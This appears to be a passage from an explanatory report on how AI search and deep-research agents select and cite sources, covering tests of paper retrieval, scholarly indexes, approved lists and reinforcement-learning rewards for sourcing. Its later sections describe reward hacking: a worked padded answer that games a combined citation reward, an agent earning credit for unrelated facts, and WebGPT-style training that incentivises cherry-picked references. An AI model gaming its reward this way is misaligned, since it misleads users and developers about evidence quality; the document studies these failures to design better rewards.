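The tool could label each page for the model instead of merging everything into a single number. A label might read "official assessment, July 2023" or "trade association, funded by manufacturers". Dates would help in cases like the one where GPT-5.6 Luna relied on an outdated PayPal page. Labels can also show that several pages share a source. When Metales and colleagues added such a note to identical reports, Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped accepting the false claims in them.

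Labels add only a few words per page, but they have to be accurate. A publisher can put a new date on old text, and a funding statement may be missing or incomplete.

### Opening the original study

Many secondary pages name the study they rely on, so an engine could cite that study directly if it can find the paper and read enough of it.

*PaperAsk* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested both steps on three models, using the ChatGPT and Gemini websites. People checked the answers, and all the papers were free to read. The table shows the percentage of requests that failed.

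| Task | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the references for 3 papers, from their titles | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Give the references for 10 papers, from their titles | 98% | 78% | 48% |
| Find all papers on a topic from a given month | 73% | 80% | 68% |
| Check 3 claims, with links to the papers | 18% | 12% | 14% |
| Check 3 claims, with the full text supplied | 3% | 1% | 3% |

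A single mistake made the whole request a failure, so the failure rates for ten papers overstate how often the model got each reference wrong. If errors on different papers were independent, GPT-4o's 98% failure rate would mean it got about 32% of individual references wrong. The same calculation gives less than 1% for requests with three papers, so asking for many papers at once did make the model much less accurate. An engine that traces pages back to studies should look for one study at a time.

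#### Papers the search didn't find

Finding papers by topic was difficult even for single requests. The models found only 33% to 38% of the papers on an expert list, and 72% to 86% of the papers they returned were counted as errors. The true error rate may be lower, because relevant papers missing from the list also counted as errors.

The models mostly found papers whose titles or abstracts closely matched the wording of the request. This supports the idea that papers are at a disadvantage when their vocabulary differs from the user's. In one case, GPT-5 found no papers from August 2023 on protecting text quality when a watermark is added to a language model's output. But when the researchers named a suitable paper and asked about it, GPT-5 described it as a good fit.

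#### Papers the model didn't read

Even with a link to the paper, the models often took their answers from somewhere else. Wu and colleagues asked for five simple details from each of 140 papers, including the last sentence of the introduction and the caption of a table. GPT-5 got at least one detail wrong for 73% of the papers and Gemini for 91%. The models often gave text from the abstract instead of the introduction's last sentence. Some of the wrong captions came from other websites, such as blogs that had paraphrased the paper.

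Supplying the full text reduced failures in checking claims from 12–18% to 1–3%. This is the strongest evidence that reading the original helps, but the researchers also switched from the websites to the API for this test, which may explain part of the improvement. In a separate experiment, they built agents that could search in several steps. GPT-5 then extracted all the details correctly for about 90% of papers, but the agents took three to five times as long to respond.

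These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones probably fail less often. But Singha Roy and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 still tends not to open pages.

### Searching a scholarly index

Another option is to search only research papers, which excludes content farms and company blogs. Asai, He and colleagues (2024) built *OpenScholar*, which searches 45 million open-access papers. It drafts an answer, criticises it, searches again to fill the gaps and revises.

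One version of OpenScholar uses a model that the researchers trained, and another uses GPT-4o with its weights unchanged. The second version's answers were 12% more correct than those of GPT-4o alone. Experts preferred the second version's answers to answers written by other experts in 70% of comparisons, but preferred those of GPT-4o alone in 32%. GPT-4o alone had no search tool, so these figures don't show how much better a scholarly index is than the open web.

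#### How Asta finds its papers

Asta, a research assistant from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), uses a similar approach, which Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa (2025) describe in *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System*. Asta turns a question into two searches of Semantic Scholar, an index of papers. One looks for keywords in about 108 million abstracts, and the other looks for passages with a similar meaning in more than 12 million open-access papers. Asta ranks the results and keeps the 50 most relevant passages. It then takes quotations from them, groups the quotations by theme and writes a section on each theme.

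To test how stable the citations are, the researchers asked Asta ten questions about the study of science itself and repeated them four days later. The answers cited 262 papers in the first round and 273 in the second. For a question on schools of thought in research evaluation, 21 of the 22 papers from the first round appeared again. For a question on whether open-access papers get cited more, only 13 of 38 did. The Jaccard similarities between the two rounds were 0.78 and 0.24 respectively. The evidence on the second question is disputed, and a reader who asked it on both days would have seen largely different research.

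In half of the reports, Asta cited more papers than it had marked as relevant during the search. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa see this as a sign of hidden selection steps. Some of the extra citations may have a simpler explanation, since Asta can also cite papers mentioned in the passages it quotes.

#### What a scholarly index leaves out

Searching only papers doesn't make the selection neutral. The journals *Scientometrics* and *PLoS ONE* and the preprint server arXiv together supplied about 30% of the references in each round. *Scientometrics* is an obvious source for these questions, but the other two cover many fields and are free to read.

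Asta can search the full text of only about one paper in nine. It can find the others through their abstracts, but it considers at most 20 abstracts per question, compared with 256 passages from open-access papers. A paywalled study that reports an important side effect only in its results section would be very hard for Asta to find.

An index of papers can also miss official assessments. EFSA publishes its opinions in a journal, but the WHO's joint press release on aspartame, the clearest short account of both reviews, isn't a paper. On contested technical questions, a scholarly index therefore works best alongside a web search that covers regulators and other public bodies.

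### Objections to approved lists

A developer could let the engine cite only websites on an approved list. Users of deep research in ChatGPT can already limit its searches to sites they trust. The main objection is that such lists favour established institutions, which are sometimes wrong. In March 2020, the WHO stated on Twitter that COVID-19 was not airborne. In July, 239 scientists backed an appeal in the journal *Clinical Infectious Diseases* to recognise airborne transmission, and the WHO later accepted that it occurs. Users of an engine limited to health agencies would not have seen this disagreement. If the list had also included journals, the engine could have cited the appeal.

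A broader list doesn't entirely solve the problem. The good sources that Anthropic's early agents overlooked included personal blogs, which few approved lists would contain. A list compiled by English speakers might also include hardly any websites in Nepali or Twi.

The engine could give pages on the list a bonus in the ranking instead of excluding all others. But a low score can have the same effect as a ban. If an expert's blog had the same scores as the health website in the table, it would rank fourth with equal weights, and a model that read only the top three pages wouldn't read it. The engine could reserve a place for the most relevant page that isn't on the list. This would sometimes let in a bad page, so the model would still have to check the page's evidence.

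#### When the paper is the problem

A rule that favours research papers could make an engine cite a bad one more often. In 1998, *The Lancet* published a paper that suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism, and the journal retracted it in 2010. An engine that simply preferred primary research would rank this paper above a newspaper article explaining the retraction. Engines can avoid the worst cases by checking each paper against a database of retractions, but most weak papers are never retracted. For those, a review that grades the quality of each study is a better safeguard.

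Industry funding, which foodwatch objected to in the evidence on aspartame, is harder to handle. Excluding all industry-funded studies would remove much of the evidence regulators have, because companies often have to supply the safety data for their own products. The engine could instead show who paid for a study and check whether independent studies reached the same result.

Credibility also depends on the claim. OpenAI gives a sample request about the economic impact of semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and weight loss. It lists drug companies' earnings reports among the reliable sources, along with peer-reviewed research. An earnings report is a good source for sales figures but a poor one for side effects, so a single credibility score for a drug company's website would be wrong for one of the two.

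#### Sources the engine can't open

None of these changes helps with a page the engine isn't allowed to read, such as a paper from one of the publishers that Grossman and colleagues found blocking Gemini. PaperAsk used only free papers, so its failure rates don't include this problem.

Developers can pay for access, but this may favour publishers with the staff to negotiate a licence over small journals. Developers can also have the engine search for a free copy, which many authors post on a preprint server or university website, although it may differ from the final version. If only the abstract is available, the engine can still cite the paper, with a note that it used only the abstract. That would be more honest than citing a blog's summary, and a reader with library access could check the full paper.

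## Changes to training

Wan and colleagues, who found that the models they tested gave little weight to scientific references, suggested that developers may need to train models differently. Training changes the model itself, so it could choose better sources without a rule in the prompt. Developers can give the model good answers to imitate, or they can use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries each question several times and each attempt receives a score, called the reward. Because the model learns to do whatever raises the reward, the main problem is finding a reward that measures good sourcing.

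### What the first raters judged

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) taught OpenAI's GPT-3 to search the web and quote the pages it used. They collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people researching questions in a text-only browser, and about 21,500 comparisons in which a person chose the better of two answers. They then trained a reward model to predict these choices. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Raters preferred its answers to the human demonstrators' 56% of the time.

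The raters judged whether a reliable reference or common knowledge backed each claim. They didn't have to judge whether the claim was true, which the researchers thought would be too difficult and subjective. They also rated how trustworthy the references were, but the training used only their overall choice between the two answers. A poor source therefore affected the training only if it changed that choice.

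DeepMind's GopherCite used a similar method. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, asked raters whether each answer was plausible and whether its quotation supported it. On questions that called for an explanation, 36% of answers passed both tests after training by imitation alone, compared with 67% after adding reinforcement learning and choosing the best of 16 answers. GopherCite took its pages from Google Search without screening out unreliable ones.

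An answer can be supported by the source it quotes and still be false. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, 59% of GopherCite's answers were plausible and supported, but only 22% were truthful and informative. For example, its answer to a question about what drinking Red Bull gives you was "wings", supported by a quote from a page about the company's slogan.

Both papers warn about misleading evidence. Menick and colleagues point out that a study can seem convincing to someone who doesn't know that others failed to replicate it. Their reward model was given only the quotation, so it couldn't detect such a problem either. Nakano and colleagues write that their procedure "incentivizes models to cherry-pick references" that raters will find convincing.

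### A correct answer as the reward

Since 2025, developers have mostly trained search agents on questions with a short, known answer, which software can check without human raters. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) describes the usual setup, in which the agent answers trivia-style questions and is rewarded for matching a reference answer. *Rufus-Air*, a training recipe from September 2026, still works this way. A language model scores the match from 0 to 1, and the agent must make at least two successful tool calls to receive any reward. The agent therefore has to look something up, but any page satisfies this requirement.

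Such a reward can teach a model a little about sources, because bad pages lead to wrong answers more often. On a contested question, it can't do even that. In GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at a question, and each attempt $i$ gets an advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Here $R_i$ is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation cover all the attempts. A positive advantage makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in that attempt, including its searches. Suppose developers include the question "Does aspartame cause cancer?" and choose "no" as the correct answer. These are four invented attempts:

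| Answer | Source | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | WHO joint press release | 1 | +1 |
| No | Sweetener trade association | 1 | +1 |
| Yes | Health website | 0 | −1 |
| Limited evidence of a hazard, but no concern within the daily limit | IARC and JECFA assessments | 0 | −1 |

Training would encourage the trade association's answer as strongly as the WHO's, and discourage the fourth answer, which is the best. Choosing "yes" instead would only favour the other side. If the developers accepted every answer, every attempt would score the same and the model would learn nothing. If they left contested questions out, the model would learn how to use sources only from questions with undisputed answers.

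An answer can be correct but poorly sourced, even on ordinary questions. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examined 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao assistant that had passed a correctness check. Of these, 85 cited several pages that went back to the same source, and another 32 ignored a conflict among the pages. *SOAR* (2026) adds that a reward for the final answer can't distinguish evidence the agent found from facts the model had already learned.

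### Rewarding the evidence too

The next step is to give credit for citations. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, used 2,234 artificial questions that require the agent to connect several facts. A language model split each question into these facts and checked whether the answer identified them, cited pages that supported them and linked them to its conclusion. The reward was

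$$R=(1-\alpha)R_o+\alpha R_o\hat R_r$$

where $R_o$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $\hat R_r$ is the share of facts that passed, relative to the best attempt. With $\alpha=0.3$, a correct answer with half as many passing facts as the best attempt earns 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85.

With plenty of room for long searches, a 30-billion-parameter model averaged 43% accuracy on four search tests after training with the new reward, compared with 37% after training on correct answers alone. On one set of questions, the model cited an average of 3.8 pages before reinforcement learning, 3.5 after training on correct answers alone and 4.3 after training with the new reward.

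This formula gives no reward for a wrong answer, however good its citations, so it still requires questions with known answers. Dropping the requirement that answers be correct isn't easy. When the researchers also rewarded a smaller model for citations in wrong answers, it did worse on all four tests than it had before reinforcement learning.

More detailed rewards don't always help. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, compared several rewards on three base models and found that the simplest reward for a correct answer did about as well or better in most settings. A possible drawback of a single score for the whole attempt is that it doesn't show which search was useful. *STAMP* (2026) therefore gives extra credit to the step that first turned up verified evidence. This could help an agent learn where to look if the verification is sound.

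#### A reward for independence and conflict

Zhao, Hao and colleagues came closest to rewarding what answers to contested questions need. Their reward model checks, in order, whether the answer's main claim has a relevant citation, whether at least two cited pages support it, whether those pages are independent, and whether the answer handles agreement or conflict properly. The first check an answer fails determines its label $y$, from 1 to 6, and an answer that passes every check gets 7. The reward is $(y-1)/6$.

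They trained the reward model on 17,477 judgements, using real search results and some pages added to create the situations they needed. They then used it to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write answers from fixed sets of pages. A separate model labelled the answers to 512 test questions. The average label rose from 2.83 to 4.19, and the share of answers labelled 5 to 7 rose from 19% to 40%. Because the pages were fixed, Qwen3-8B learned to use evidence better but not to search for it.

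Because of the order of the checks, an answer that cites two newspaper copies of the WHO's joint press release oddly earns more than one that cites only the release itself. Citing only the release fails the second check and earns 1/6, while citing the two copies passes that check, fails the third and earns 2/6. When all the retrieved pages go back to one source, a truthful answer can't get beyond label 3, so a model can score higher only if the reward model makes a mistake.

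### Grading long reports

A rubric, or list of criteria, can grade a report that has no single correct answer. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) builds research tasks with criteria attached, and Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained an agent on about 9,000 open-ended questions in this way. For a question $x$ and report $y$, the score is

$$S(x,y)=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,g_k(y)}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0}w_k}$$

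where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $g_k$ is a language model's grade of 0, 0.5 or 1. Criteria with negative weights punish bad habits, such as copying text word for word to make citations look accurate.

After imitation training, the agent averaged 53.9 points on four tests of long answers. Reinforcement learning raised this to 65.6, about the same as OpenAI's deep research agent (64.9). Removing a separate reward for citations made little difference, so most of the gain came from the rubrics.

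For most questions, a language model wrote the first criteria after a web search and added more during training after comparing the agent's reports. On a disputed question, this could build the search engine's bias into the reward. If the first search mostly returned pages from sweetener companies, the rubric might reward reports for repeating their arguments. The method also drops new criteria on which all the reports score the same. If every report left out an important dissenting study, the method would drop a new criterion requiring it, although the model would need that criterion to learn to include the study.

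### Teaching credibility and conflict

Developers can also train a model to use credibility labels. *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (2024) fine-tuned models on about 15,000 examples in which each document had such a label, because even ChatGPT made little use of labels in its prompt. But the paper based some of the labels on how well a document matched the question, and a trade association's page called "Is aspartame safe?" could score very well on that measure.

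*CrEst* (2025) instead treats a document as more credible if it agrees with the others in the search results. According to its limitations section, this can fail when most of the documents are unreliable. A network that publishes the same claim on many websites could create that situation.

Before training a model to handle disagreement, developers have to decide what it should do. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) sets out possible targets, although the study did not train a model. Under these targets, an answer should use the newer source when another is out of date, ignore a source that is wrong, and summarise the different views neutrally when opinions or research findings conflict.

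Researchers tested models on 458 questions, 115 of which had conflicting opinions or findings. On those 115, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved as intended 36% of the time with an ordinary prompt, 73% when it first had to identify the type of conflict, and 88% when the researchers told it the type. Rewarding the intended behaviour during training might make it the default.

In many technical disputes, though, the sides mostly disagree about the type of dispute, with one side seeing conflicting research and the other misinformation. A model that classified vaccines and autism as conflicting research would learn to produce false balance, and the best model in the study identified the type correctly only 65% of the time.

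### A combined reward and how to cheat it

A reward for contested questions could have one term for each of the four tests of good sourcing:

$$R=w_S S+w_C C+w_I I+w_P P$$

The weights add up to 1. $S$ is the share of citations that support their sentences, and $C$ is the share that lead to primary research, official assessments or systematic reviews. $I$ is the number of different studies and assessments behind the citations, divided by the number of citations. $P$ measures proportion:

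$$P=\sum_j\min(a_j,e_j)$$

Here $a_j$ is the share of the answer's words about position $j$, and $e_j$ is the share that specialists think the evidence warrants.

Suppose specialists want 70% of an answer on aspartame and cancer to explain why assessors consider aspartame safe within the daily limit, and 30% to cover the evidence of a possible risk. A focused answer uses 60% of its words on safety and 40% on the possible risk, and cites the IARC and JECFA assessments, the French study and a newspaper article about that study. A padded answer uses 30% of its words on the French study and the rest on how aspartame tastes and how companies make it. It accurately cites the French study and nine unrelated papers.

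| | Focused answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Closeness to primary evidence | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Independence | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Proportion | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Reward with equal weights | 0.850 | 0.825 |
| Reward with weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.840 | 0.930 |

Proportion is the hardest term to measure, so a developer might give it a low weight, and the padded answer would then win easily. The padded answer almost wins even with equal weights. A better solution is to count an irrelevant citation as a failure in the first three terms. The padded answer would then score 0.1 on each, and its reward with the second set of weights would fall to 0.12.

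Models do find such loopholes. When Zhang, Lv and colleagues stopped checking that the facts were connected to the answer, their agent learned to get credit for unrelated facts. They also counted at most 20 cited pages per answer, so that the agent couldn't raise its score by citing more.

The combined reward also has the opposite loophole, because an answer with a single citation can get full marks for support, closeness and independence. Developers could require a source for each main position, which would be fairer than requiring two for every claim.

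### Who should grade contested questions

Most careful readers can check whether a page supports a sentence, but judging whether an answer gives each view due weight takes knowledge of the field. Cattan and colleagues used annotators with expertise in linguistics, which helps them see that two pages disagree but not which one has the better evidence. For GopherCite, Menick and colleagues kept only raters who usually agreed with the researchers. That makes the ratings more consistent, but it also builds the researchers' judgement into them.

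Developers could ask specialists on different sides of a dispute how much of an answer each position should get, then give full reward to any answer within the range they suggest. If one specialist would give the safety assessments 60% of the answer and another 80%, an answer that gave them 65% would get full reward. Developers would have to publish the specialists' names and interests, since the people who know a product's data best may work for its manufacturer.

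A language model could do the routine checks, but Song and colleagues found that models favour certain websites, and this one may too. When it checks whether a source supports a claim, it should see the text without the website's name.

Human raters may also prefer familiar sources. Suppose two answers are equally good, but raters choose the one that cites a well-known newspaper 60% of the time. A reward model like WebGPT's would learn to score that answer higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. The gap is small, but a system that always keeps the highest-scoring answer would choose the one that cites the newspaper every time.

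There is only indirect evidence that raters' viewpoints affect a model's answers. Nakano and colleagues asked one version of WebGPT "What does a wedding look like?" 64 times. Twenty answers mentioned America, and only four focused on another named culture. Possible causes include the raters' viewpoints, GPT-3's training data and the search results.

Raters may also reward answers that match their own opinions. In a test of 60 questions, the WebGPT models seemed to give inaccurate answers more often when a question assumed a myth was true, as in "Why did the government fake the moon landing?" The sample was too small for a firm conclusion, and the raters may not have been the cause. Developers could test raters directly by first asking their opinion on a dispute, then showing them equally well-supported answers on each side, with the source names swapped for half the raters.

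Both early papers suggest debate as a remedy, in which one model looks for evidence against another's answer. This could expose a cherry-picked study that a rater would otherwise accept. The rater would still have to decide how much the objection matters, and a skilful argument for a weak position could make the dispute look more even than it is.
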